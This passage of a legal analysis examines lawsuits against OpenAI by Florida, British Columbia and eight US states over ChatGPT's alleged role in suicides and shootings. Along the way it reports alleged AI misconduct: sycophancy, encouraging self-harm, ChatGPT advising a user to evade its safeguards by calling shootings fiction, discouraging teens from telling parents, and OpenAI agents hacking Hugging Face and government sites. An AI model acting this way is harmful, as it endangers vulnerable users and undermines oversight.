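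Florida gives little detail about what a safer design would be. It says OpenAI could have left out the harmful features, followed its scientists' advice on testing and kept its safety teams. But keeping a safety team is a management decision, not a chatbot design. More useful alternatives would include reliable age checks, automatic alerts to parents and a firm rule for ending dangerous conversations. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court declined to require proof of a safer design, so the claim could still succeed without one. The lack of detail would still matter to jurors deciding whether OpenAI could reasonably have done better.

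In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after admitting that the model had become too supportive and "disingenuous". Florida uses this admission against the model that Raine and the others used. The withdrawal is good evidence that a less sycophantic model was feasible, but the update cannot have contributed to Raine's death, because OpenAI released it on 25 April, two weeks after he died.

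### Missing warnings and the duty of care

In its failure-to-warn count, Florida seeks less than a redesign. It says OpenAI should have told users that ChatGPT might make unprompted suggestions about self-harm or violence, and that teenagers might become addicted to it or suffer cognitive decline. To win, the state must show that OpenAI knew or should have known of each danger, that its warnings were inadequate, and that a better warning would probably have prevented harm.

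In the case of criminal advice, Florida should find it easiest to prove that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI warned in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, an earlier model, that the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe requests. OpenAI can answer that it published this warning, but few parents read technical reports. Its general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes is a weak answer, because "mistakes" suggests wrong facts, not encouragement to die.

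Whether Florida can prove that a warning would have helped depends on who would have read it. A warning might have led parents to keep a child off ChatGPT or watch for signs of dependence. It would hardly have stopped a man planning a mass shooting, and his victims would never have seen it. The count therefore fits the alleged harm to children much better than the FSU shooting.

Florida's negligence claim concerns OpenAI's conduct rather than the product itself. The state says OpenAI had a duty to take care in designing, testing and marketing ChatGPT, and breached it in all three. This argument has some support in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), where Florida's Supreme Court held that a person whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others generally owes them a duty to reduce it. Causation is harder to prove, especially when another person's crime comes between the company's conduct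 and the harm.

To prove gross negligence, Florida must show that the defendants consciously disregarded a danger to life. Its best evidence is the alleged decision to overrule GPT-4o's testers, which, if true, could also allow punitive damages. OpenAI would presumably reply that a short test does not prove indifference, so internal records of what the testers had found before the alleged decision would matter a great deal.

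All four counts also raise the problem of whose losses Florida can claim. The families of the dead have their own suits, and a state ordinarily cannot collect damages that belong to them. Florida could try to recover its own spending, such as on policing or medical care, but the complaint gives no figures. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's attempt to recover the public cost of gun violence from gun makers, and criticised it as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. An attorney general has broader powers than a county, but OpenAI will probably cite the case. The limits on whose losses Florida can claim may threaten its product-liability claims more than the novelty of chatbots does.

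### Whether a chatbot is a product

Courts have usually refused to apply product liability to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. OpenAI makes a similar argument about ChatGPT. In October 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three private suits over the FSU shooting, saying that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

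The leading ruling against that position is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of her claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as inadequate age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

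That distinction would probably save part of Florida's case. Age checks, parental controls and the default memory setting are ordinary software features, and a court can assess them without judging what ChatGPT said. The answers that Ikner received look more like the contents of the encyclopedia. Sycophancy is harder to classify because OpenAI's training produces it and can change it, but users encounter it only through words. A court could reasonably treat a general tendency to flatter as part of the design without treating each flattering sentence as a separate defect.

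If OpenAI won this argument, it would defeat the two strict-liability counts but not the whole suit, because a service provider can still be negligent or advertise deceptively.

*Garcia* is a federal trial court's ruling, so the Florida judge hearing the state's case may find it persuasive but does not have to follow it. Florida trial courts must follow the state's Supreme Court and appeals courts, and the US Supreme Court on federal questions. Conway was deciding whether the case could go forward, so she assumed Garcia's allegations were true. Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court could review her reasoning. A ruling on OpenAI's motion in the FSU suits may be more influential because it would concern the same chatbot as the state's case and some of the same facts, but it would not be binding either. No decision on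 that motion had been reported by early December.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 is the US statute that shields online services from liability for content provided by others. If a user posts a threat on a social network, a victim generally cannot sue the network as though it had written the threat. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Doe v. America Online* (2001) that this protection bars negligence claims under state law. That decision binds the judge in Florida's case, so a successful Section 230 defence would seriously weaken the negligence counts.

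OpenAI would have to show that someone else provided the harmful information. This is difficult because the statute counts anyone even partly responsible for creating content as a provider of it. Raine and Ikner supplied questions, and millions of people wrote the text OpenAI trained its models on, but ChatGPT composed the replies itself.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that ChatGPT is a neutral tool for rearranging third-party information, because the model derives its patterns from other people's writing and a user can steer it towards almost any answer. That description might fit when ChatGPT quotes a web page it has just found. It does not fit Florida's main allegations, which concern encouragement, personal advice and a manner of speaking that OpenAI trained into the model.

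The US Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 protects content that an AI system generates. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it would not during arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, but remarks at a hearing are not law. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* does not settle the question either, because Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked her to dismiss the case. Judging by the statute's wording, Section 230 is probably the weakest of OpenAI's three main defences.

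### Whether the output is protected speech

The First Amendment could protect OpenAI even if Section 230 does not. American courts have long resisted holding speakers liable for crimes their words may have inspired. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a federal court in Florida dismissed a claim that years of violent television had led a teenager to kill an elderly neighbour. The court worried that broadcasters could not know which of millions of viewers might react violently, and would have to censor what they showed to everyone.

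In *Garcia*, Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, because the defendants had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She left open whether such output could be speech, and she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. The same dispute has reached the FSU suits. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow argues the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

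The Constitution probably gives ChatGPT's answers some protection. People use it to read about politics, religion and history, and a state that could freely punish its answers could control much of what they learn. But even protected speech can lead to liability. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had accepted, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI has made no comparable admission.

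ChatGPT also differs from television in that it replies to one person and can take account of what that person has just said, while a broadcaster sends the same programme to everyone. This helps Florida because someone who describes a suicide plan gives ChatGPT information about the danger that the broadcasters in *Zamora* lacked.

The defence is therefore strong where ChatGPT gave facts that anyone could look up, such as the hours when a student union is busy, and weaker against claims that it encouraged individual users to commit suicide. It has little force against Florida's claims about false advertising or children's data, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and the rules on data collection do not depend on ChatGPT's output.

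### Altman's personal liability

To hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for the company's conduct, Florida must generally show that he took part in the wrongdoing or, for some consumer-protection claims, that he knew about it and had the power to control it. Florida alleges that he personally chose which features went into ChatGPT and overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o.

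Those allegations matter more than the many pages about his earlier career and his brief dismissal by OpenAI's board in November 2023. Former colleagues' accusations that he lied may help explain why the state does not trust him, but American courts generally do not let a party use evidence of someone's bad character to prove that they acted wrongly on a particular occasion. The claim that OpenAI gave its long-term safety team only 1–2% of its computing power, after promising 20%, is more relevant, though it provides little evidence about any particular feature of ChatGPT.

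Florida may also struggle to bring Altman before its courts, since he lives in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the president of the company behind 7-Eleven faced a negligence suit over an attack at one of its Florida stores. The state's Supreme Court held that Florida courts had no jurisdiction over him, because he had acted only as a corporate officer and outside the state. The decision leaves an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct. Florida can argue that the deception count against Altman falls within this exception, but that argument is harder to make because the state left him out of the fraud count.

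### The return to state court and the request for an injunction

OpenAI moved the case from the circuit court in Highlands County to the federal court in Fort Pierce, where it was assigned to Judge Aileen Cannon. OpenAI argued that the suit raised a federal question because one count refers to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the federal law on data about children under 13. On 10 July Florida asked the court to return the case to state court, saying that it was suing only under state law and cited the federal act only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, Mealey's reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

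Florida won that dispute in September. The federal court held that it had no jurisdiction over the state-law claims and that "complete preemption" did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. In complete preemption, a rare form, a claim brought under state law counts as a federal one from the start. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law bars particular claims.

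On 28 September Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. It would also restrict the chatbot's first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The state argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly called for such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

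The motion cites the attack on Hugging Face and other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including attempts to hack US government websites. It also cites reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by models. According to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), most of the incidents examined by then were not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had recently paused training of its most capable models until it could improve their safeguards.

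Florida's request to control model development goes well beyond its June complaint, which is about conversations with ChatGPT and does not mention agents breaking into computer systems. A judge would want to know how an attack on a software company supports an urgent order under claims about consumers and children. The order would also control research that OpenAI does mainly in California. OpenAI's voluntary pause weakens the case for urgency, though Florida can reply that OpenAI could end it at any time.

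The narrower requests have better prospects. A judge could order OpenAI to stop making particular safety claims, or to get parental consent before collecting young children's data, without supervising its research. Keeping every minor off ChatGPT would raise a serious free-speech problem, because in 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. A rule against a chatbot saying "I" would face a similar challenge. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

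### The criminal investigation of the FSU shooting

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026, saying its activities had "facilitated" the FSU shooting (Fabbro, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). On 21 April he opened a criminal investigation. He accused ChatGPT of acting as an accomplice by giving the suspect tactical advice on weapons, timing and location, and said he was considering whether OpenAI could be criminally liable (Law360, *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, 2026).

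The accomplice theory relies on Florida's law on principals, which treats a person who aids or counsels a crime as though they had committed it. For the FSU shooting, the crime would be murder. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accomplice consciously intended the crime to happen and said or did something to help. A person who knew of Ikner's plan and gave him advice to help him carry it out might well meet that test.

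ChatGPT is not a legal person, so the state cannot charge it, and any apparent intent in its answers does not automatically belong to OpenAI. A company's criminal intent normally comes from the people who act for it. The civil complaint does not allege that any employee read Ikner's messages before the attack, let alone wanted it to happen. Training a model that sometimes gives dangerous answers is very different from intending a particular murder.

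Manslaughter by culpable negligence would be a more plausible charge because it does not require an intent to kill. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that OpenAI showed a reckless disregard for human life and that this caused the deaths. OpenAI's 2023 statement that a model might advise on crimes would help to show that it knew of a general risk. But prosecutors would still have to show that its precautions were reckless and that ChatGPT's answers made a difference to a man who already had a gun and a plan.

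Florida has charged a company over deaths before. In 1999, prosecutors in Miami charged SabreTech, an aircraft-maintenance firm, with murder and manslaughter after a ValuJet crash that killed 110 people. Workers at its facility had mishandled oxygen generators, which caused a fire on the plane. Two years later, the prosecutors dropped the homicide charges when SabreTech pleaded no contest to a lesser offence involving hazardous waste and agreed to donate $500,000. The company's conduct was much more directly linked to the deaths in that case, which involved no gunman.

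Judging by their subpoenas, prosecutors seem to be trying to identify who was responsible for the relevant decisions. They requested information about OpenAI's policies and training on threats of harm, as well as organisational charts and lists of ChatGPT employees for three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Those employees may be reluctant to testify in the civil case while they could face charges, and unlike the company, they have the right to refuse to incriminate themselves.

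The investigation was "ongoing" when the state filed its civil suit, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. No charges against OpenAI or its employees had been reported by early December.

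## British Columbia's claim that OpenAI should have warned the police

British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. Its suit is mainly about what OpenAI's employees knew, whereas Florida's is about what ChatGPT told its users. About eight months before a mass shooting in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI banned the future attacker's account and decided not to call the police. The province wants OpenAI to cover some of what the shooting has cost it. To win, it must show that OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police and that a call would probably have prevented the attack.

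### What OpenAI knew

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

OpenAI does not dispute the basic facts about Van Rootselaar's account. It considered notifying the police, decided against it, and banned the account in June 2025, according to CP24's *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says* (2026). She got around the ban by opening a second account. The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI approached the police only after the shooting. In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

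OpenAI said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral, which required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Victims' families who are suing, however, allege that OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). The province, which is also suing, alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP, Canada's national police force, and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Survivors and witnesses who filed 30 more suits in September accuse executives of putting OpenAI's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

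No court has tested these allegations. If internal records show that trained reviewers considered the threat credible, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen violence. If the records show that staff disagreed over ambiguous messages, the decision not to warn the police will look more like a reasonable judgement that turned out badly.

The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get past its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional, and had called an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer "super cute". But any of these messages sent after June 2025 cannot show what OpenAI knew when it banned the first account.

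### Suing for the province's own losses

The province's central claim is that OpenAI was negligent in failing to notify the police. The province also alleges that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" although its protections were "inadequate and unenforced". Before the filing, Premier David Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation over the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

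While the families are suing over deaths, injuries and trauma, the province wants to recover its own spending, including the cost of a new school to replace the one where the shooting took place. Reidar Mogerman, one of the province's lawyers, told CP24, "They're hard costs, they're out-of-pocket costs." The federal and provincial governments plan to spend $200 million on the school and a health centre, according to a CKOM headline. The $200 million is not the size of the claim, because Ottawa is paying part of it and the province would have to explain why OpenAI should pay for a health centre.

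A government can recover the cost of damage to its property like any other owner. Courts are less willing to let it recover the cost of public services. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court refused to make a railway pay for a city's emergency response to a derailment. It held that taxpayers normally bear such costs unless a legislature decides otherwise. The cost of replacing the school falls between these two categories. Gunfire damages a building, but OpenAI can argue that the province chose to replace this one because of what had happened there. California also generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses.

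The B.C. government (2026) compares the case with its suits against tobacco and opioid manufacturers. It brought those suits under special statutes that gave it a direct right to recover health-care costs, but it has no such statute for AI companies. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the province's determination than of its chances of winning.

### Why the province sued in California

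Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said the province had sued in California because that is where OpenAI decided not to report the account. The company's headquarters, executives and internal records are also there. The families had another reason to sue in California. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, and the largest punitive award in the country's history is $1.5 million, according to the families' lawyers, quoted by CP24 (2026). British Columbia law also bars the estates of murdered children from claiming damages from OpenAI. These limits matter much less to a government trying to recover its money.

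In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits so that they could proceed in British Columbia. It argued that the shooting "implicates British Columbian institutions, law, and public policy", including the province's policing, mental-health treatment and gun regulation. It also argued that many witnesses are beyond a California court's subpoena power, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

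American judges can dismiss a case when a foreign court would be a much more suitable place for it. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), which concerned a plane crash in Scotland, the US Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local claimant's, and that a case should not ordinarily stay in the United States just because the foreign law is less favourable to the claimant. Both holdings would help OpenAI if it sought dismissal, though the location of its decision-makers would not.

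OpenAI made the opposite request in another Canadian case, arguing that a copyright lawsuit filed by news publishers in Ontario belonged in an American court. It lost its appeal in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, because the cases involve different witnesses and events.

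On 19 November, OpenAI also asked the judge to throw out the Tumbler Ridge suits on free-speech grounds, comparing conversations with AI to books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That defence has less force against the province's main claim, which is about OpenAI's managers not phoning the police. No ruling on either request had appeared by early December.

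### When the law requires a warning

In California and British Columbia, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. A customer who overhears a threat in a café can legally ignore it. The law makes exceptions for people who helped create the danger, and for people with a special relationship to the victim or the dangerous person.

*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the best-known case involving such a relationship. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

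California's Supreme Court allowed her parents to sue the therapists. It held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim if the therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence. This could mean warning the victim or calling the police.

The court soon limited the duty to warn in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a teenager who had threatened to kill a young child in his neighbourhood but had not said which one. He killed a boy within a day. The court found that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the threat did not identify a victim. State legislators later restricted therapists' liability in a similar way.

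British Columbia therefore needs to know whether Van Rootselaar's messages pointed to particular people or to her school. In Lee's *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, a Canadian lawyer says OpenAI's reviewers found a credible and specific threat against real people. That is still an allegation, and even a specific threat may not make its targets identifiable.

The judge may apply British Columbia's law instead of California's. That would not clearly help the province because, as Lee points out, no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company has a duty to warn.

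### Whether a chatbot company should have the same duty

The case for extending *Tarasoff* starts with what OpenAI knew. People confide in ChatGPT much as they might in a therapist, and the province says OpenAI's staff read alarming messages and understood them. The company may have been the only organisation that knew about the messages, and it could have called the police with almost no effort or expense.

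But a therapist is trained to assess patients and does so in person, often over months, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI sees text from a stranger who may be joking or writing a novel. Courts have also been reluctant to find a special relationship between an online service and its users. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a social network had no duty to protect a user who died after buying drugs from another member. OpenAI's position is weaker than that network's if OpenAI's staff singled out one user as dangerous. It is weaker still if ChatGPT encouraged that user's plans, because OpenAI would then have contributed to the danger and the province might not need to prove a special relationship.

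Privacy is a serious objection to a broad duty to warn. Some people will stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts if they fear a visit from the police, and some of them might otherwise have accepted advice to get help. The therapists in *Tarasoff* made a similar argument, and the court decided that protecting a threatened person mattered more. OpenAI had already reviewed Van Rootselaar's messages, so the remaining question was whether to share what it had found.

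False alarms are a bigger problem for OpenAI than for a therapist because OpenAI has so many users. According to MobileSyrup, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company has to look for signs of violence while protecting the privacy of more than one billion people. Suppose that 1,000 of a billion users are planning a serious attack. If OpenAI caught 90% of them and wrongly reported only one in every 100,000 other users, the police would receive 900 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones. These figures are invented, but they show why even an accurate system could produce mostly false alarms. In some of those cases, police would send armed officers to the home of a person in a mental-health crisis.

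A narrower duty would avoid much of this. A court could require a report only when trained reviewers had concluded that a user posed a credible threat to others. OpenAI would not have to investigate every violent message, and the police would get far fewer reports. But a company could escape the duty by reviewing less, which is a good reason for legislators to set the rules instead.

Lee argues that the province could pass a mandatory reporting law in a single legislative session, while the lawsuit will take years. Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general of the province, has also called for such a law. In a separate statement, the province said it had asked Ottawa for "clear reporting thresholds" for AI companies (B.C. government, 2026). OpenAI could cite that request as evidence that no clear threshold existed in 2025.

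### OpenAI's new rules on calling the police

OpenAI changed its criteria for referring users to the police soon after the shooting. In a letter to the Canadian government in late February 2026, it said it had made them more flexible because a dangerous user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. It said that under the new criteria it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised Canadian police a direct contact.

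OpenAI has pledged to get better at detecting banned users who return, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). That could matter as much as the new threshold, since Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through her second account. Kwon says automated systems search for warning signs, and people make the hardest decisions under standards meant to limit their discretion.

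Under the federal rules of evidence, the province cannot use these changes to prove that OpenAI was negligent before it made them. The rule exists so that companies do not put off fixing a problem for fear of looking guilty. The province could still cite the new criteria to show that reporting the account was feasible, if OpenAI disputed that.

### Would a call have prevented the attack?

Even if OpenAI had a duty to call the police, the province must prove that the company's failure to do so caused the losses. Lawyers divide this into factual causation (whether the harm would have happened anyway) and legal causation (whether the connection is close enough to hold the defendant liable).

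To prove factual causation, the province has to show what would have happened if OpenAI had warned the police. The police would have had to identify Van Rootselaar from the report, take it seriously and act in a way that prevented an attack about eight months later. They had the powers to act, since Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize a person's guns on safety grounds, without proving a crime, and can take someone who appears mentally ill and dangerous for a medical examination.

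The police also already knew about the shooter. The RCMP said after the shooting that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to the owner. The province can argue that a report about planned gun violence would have shown officers that the danger was much greater than they had thought. OpenAI can reply that the police already had good reason to worry and still gave the guns back. *Tarasoff* shows that calling the police does not always prevent violence, since the campus police detained Poddar and let him go.

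The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". In court, it must show that a call probably would have prevented it, not just that it could have. Testimony from the officers who would have handled the report may therefore matter as much as anything OpenAI wrote.

That testimony could hurt the province's case. The RCMP polices most of British Columbia under contract with the provincial government, which also funds the schools and mental-health services. OpenAI will probably argue that the police, schools and health services also missed warning signs. If a jury agreed, it could reduce what the province recovers or decide that a call to the police would have changed nothing.

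### Whether the attacker's crime breaks the chain

Van Rootselaar, not OpenAI, chose to kill, and a later crime by another person can relieve a careless defendant of liability. But it usually doesn't if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a guard who leaves a bank's door unlocked overnight can still be at least partly liable for a burglary.

*Landeros v. Flood* (1976), another decision of California's Supreme Court, is a close parallel. A doctor treated a baby for injuries that suggested abuse but did not report them, and the child was severely beaten again after returning home. The court held that the doctor could still be liable for the later injuries if the abuse was reasonably foreseeable. But California had a statute requiring doctors to report suspected abuse, and in 2025 the state had no equivalent for chatbot companies.

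Whether the attack was foreseeable would depend largely on what OpenAI's reviewers wrote in June 2025. The company can point to the long gap before the attack and to later events in Van Rootselaar's life. Still, a judge who had found that OpenAI had a duty to report a credible threat of gun violence would be unlikely to call a shooting unforeseeable. OpenAI's better defences are that it had no duty to report and that calling the police would not have prevented the attack.

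### How claimants get chat records

Sharma said the province had asked OpenAI for Van Rootselaar's chat history before suing and that the company had refused. "We should all be asking them why," she told reporters. But OpenAI generally had no duty to give the records to a potential opponent.

American courts give claimants broad access to a company's documents only after they sue. This puts claimants in a difficult position, because a complaint must include enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the best evidence may be inside the company. There are some ways around this:

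- A Canadian court can order a company caught up in someone else's wrongdoing to disclose information before a suit begins.
- An American court can order a company to provide evidence for a foreign case, including one that a claimant is seriously preparing but has not yet filed.
- Police and regulators can use their own powers, though they do not automatically share what they find.

The office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is independent of the government, ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In October, the office announced that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

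After suing, a claimant can demand any relevant documents that are not excessively burdensome to produce, and can question employees under oath. If the company refuses, a judge can compel it. In the American copyright cases, a court ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT logs, which OpenAI (2025) opposed. One user's history is far smaller. The internal messages between reviewers and executives may be even more valuable to the province than the chats.

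Records obtained for a lawsuit do not automatically become public, and OpenAI tried to keep Van Rootselaar's logs sealed, citing Canadian privacy law and the RCMP's continuing investigation, among other reasons. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of that request and ordered that the logs be released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. Conversations containing practical advice on making explosives and other weapons will stay sealed for now.

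Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. That federal law generally prevents communications services from disclosing the contents of users' messages, even in response to a civil subpoena. Her finding was part of a dispute about sealing, so it does not settle the question for other courts. If the act did cover ChatGPT, OpenAI could use it to withhold chats from claimants in many other cases.

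## Eight US states' consumer-protection suits over ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, and they can win on that ground without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Their task is easier than that of British Columbia, which has to prove that a call to the police would probably have prevented a shooting. The eight states took their approach from state litigation against Meta, which agreed in August to a settlement of up to $18 billion. No ruling in the eight cases had appeared by early December.

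### From warning letters to lawsuits

State attorneys general had been warning AI companies for more than a year. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Internal documents had shown that Meta allowed its AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". In December, 42 attorneys general signed another letter about chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their delusions. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* names signatories from five of the eight states that later sued together.

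A few states had meanwhile sued over companion chatbots. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, under its consumer-protection and privacy laws. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* called the complaint a template that other states could adapt to their own statutes. The October suits fit that prediction, making the same kinds of claim against a much larger company. But Character.AI sells conversations with invented characters, while OpenAI promotes ChatGPT as a general assistant, so the eight states have to show that ChatGPT acts like a companion.

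On 12 June 2026, New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covered records on advertising, health data, the treatment of children and older people, and sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was cooperating. That investigation was still open in October, so the eight states sued without waiting for its results.

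On 3 August 2026, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, responded to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents with a letter to Sam Altman. They wrote that OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe posed an imminent risk. According to the Iowa Attorney General, they told the company to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could run them responsibly. Eight of those states have now sued OpenAI: Florida, Texas and six of the October group.

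Texas sued on 23 October, nine days after the eight coordinated suits, bringing the number of US states suing OpenAI to ten. California and Oregon made it twelve in November. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's main competitors, was funding the US Senate campaign of Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general. That is a reason to question Paxton's motives, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI misled Texans. Seven of the eight attorneys general who filed the coordinated suits are also Republicans, but Arizona's, Kris Mayes, is a Democrat.

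### What the eight complaints allege

Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Iowa planned to pay its outside lawyers a contingent fee, a share of whatever the state recovers. Such a fee lets a small state afford an expensive case, but it gives the lawyers a reason to prefer a large payment to changes in ChatGPT.

The complaints allege that OpenAI offered reassurance by presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable" and giving its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+. The states also say the company created a false impression of caution through its nonprofit origins and a broken pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They cite whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI knew about the dangers while releasing model after model with too little testing.

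Like Florida, the states object to ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion, which they say OpenAI used to make people dependent on ChatGPT and keep them talking.

Arkansas and Iowa adapted this shared case differently. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas filed a 73-page complaint against eight OpenAI companies. Besides deception, Arkansas alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act by collecting children's data without proper age checks and keeping it too long. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition objects to the lack of warnings and of restrictions on children's use. The petition cites parents' suits over a child's suicide and over a teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that a combination of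 drugs was safe. Iowa also brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

In one of the more specific claims about children, Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Investigators could test that claim with trial accounts. Idaho went much further and blamed OpenAI for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (quoted in Fortune, 2026, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*), a claim that a consumer court has no obvious way to assess.

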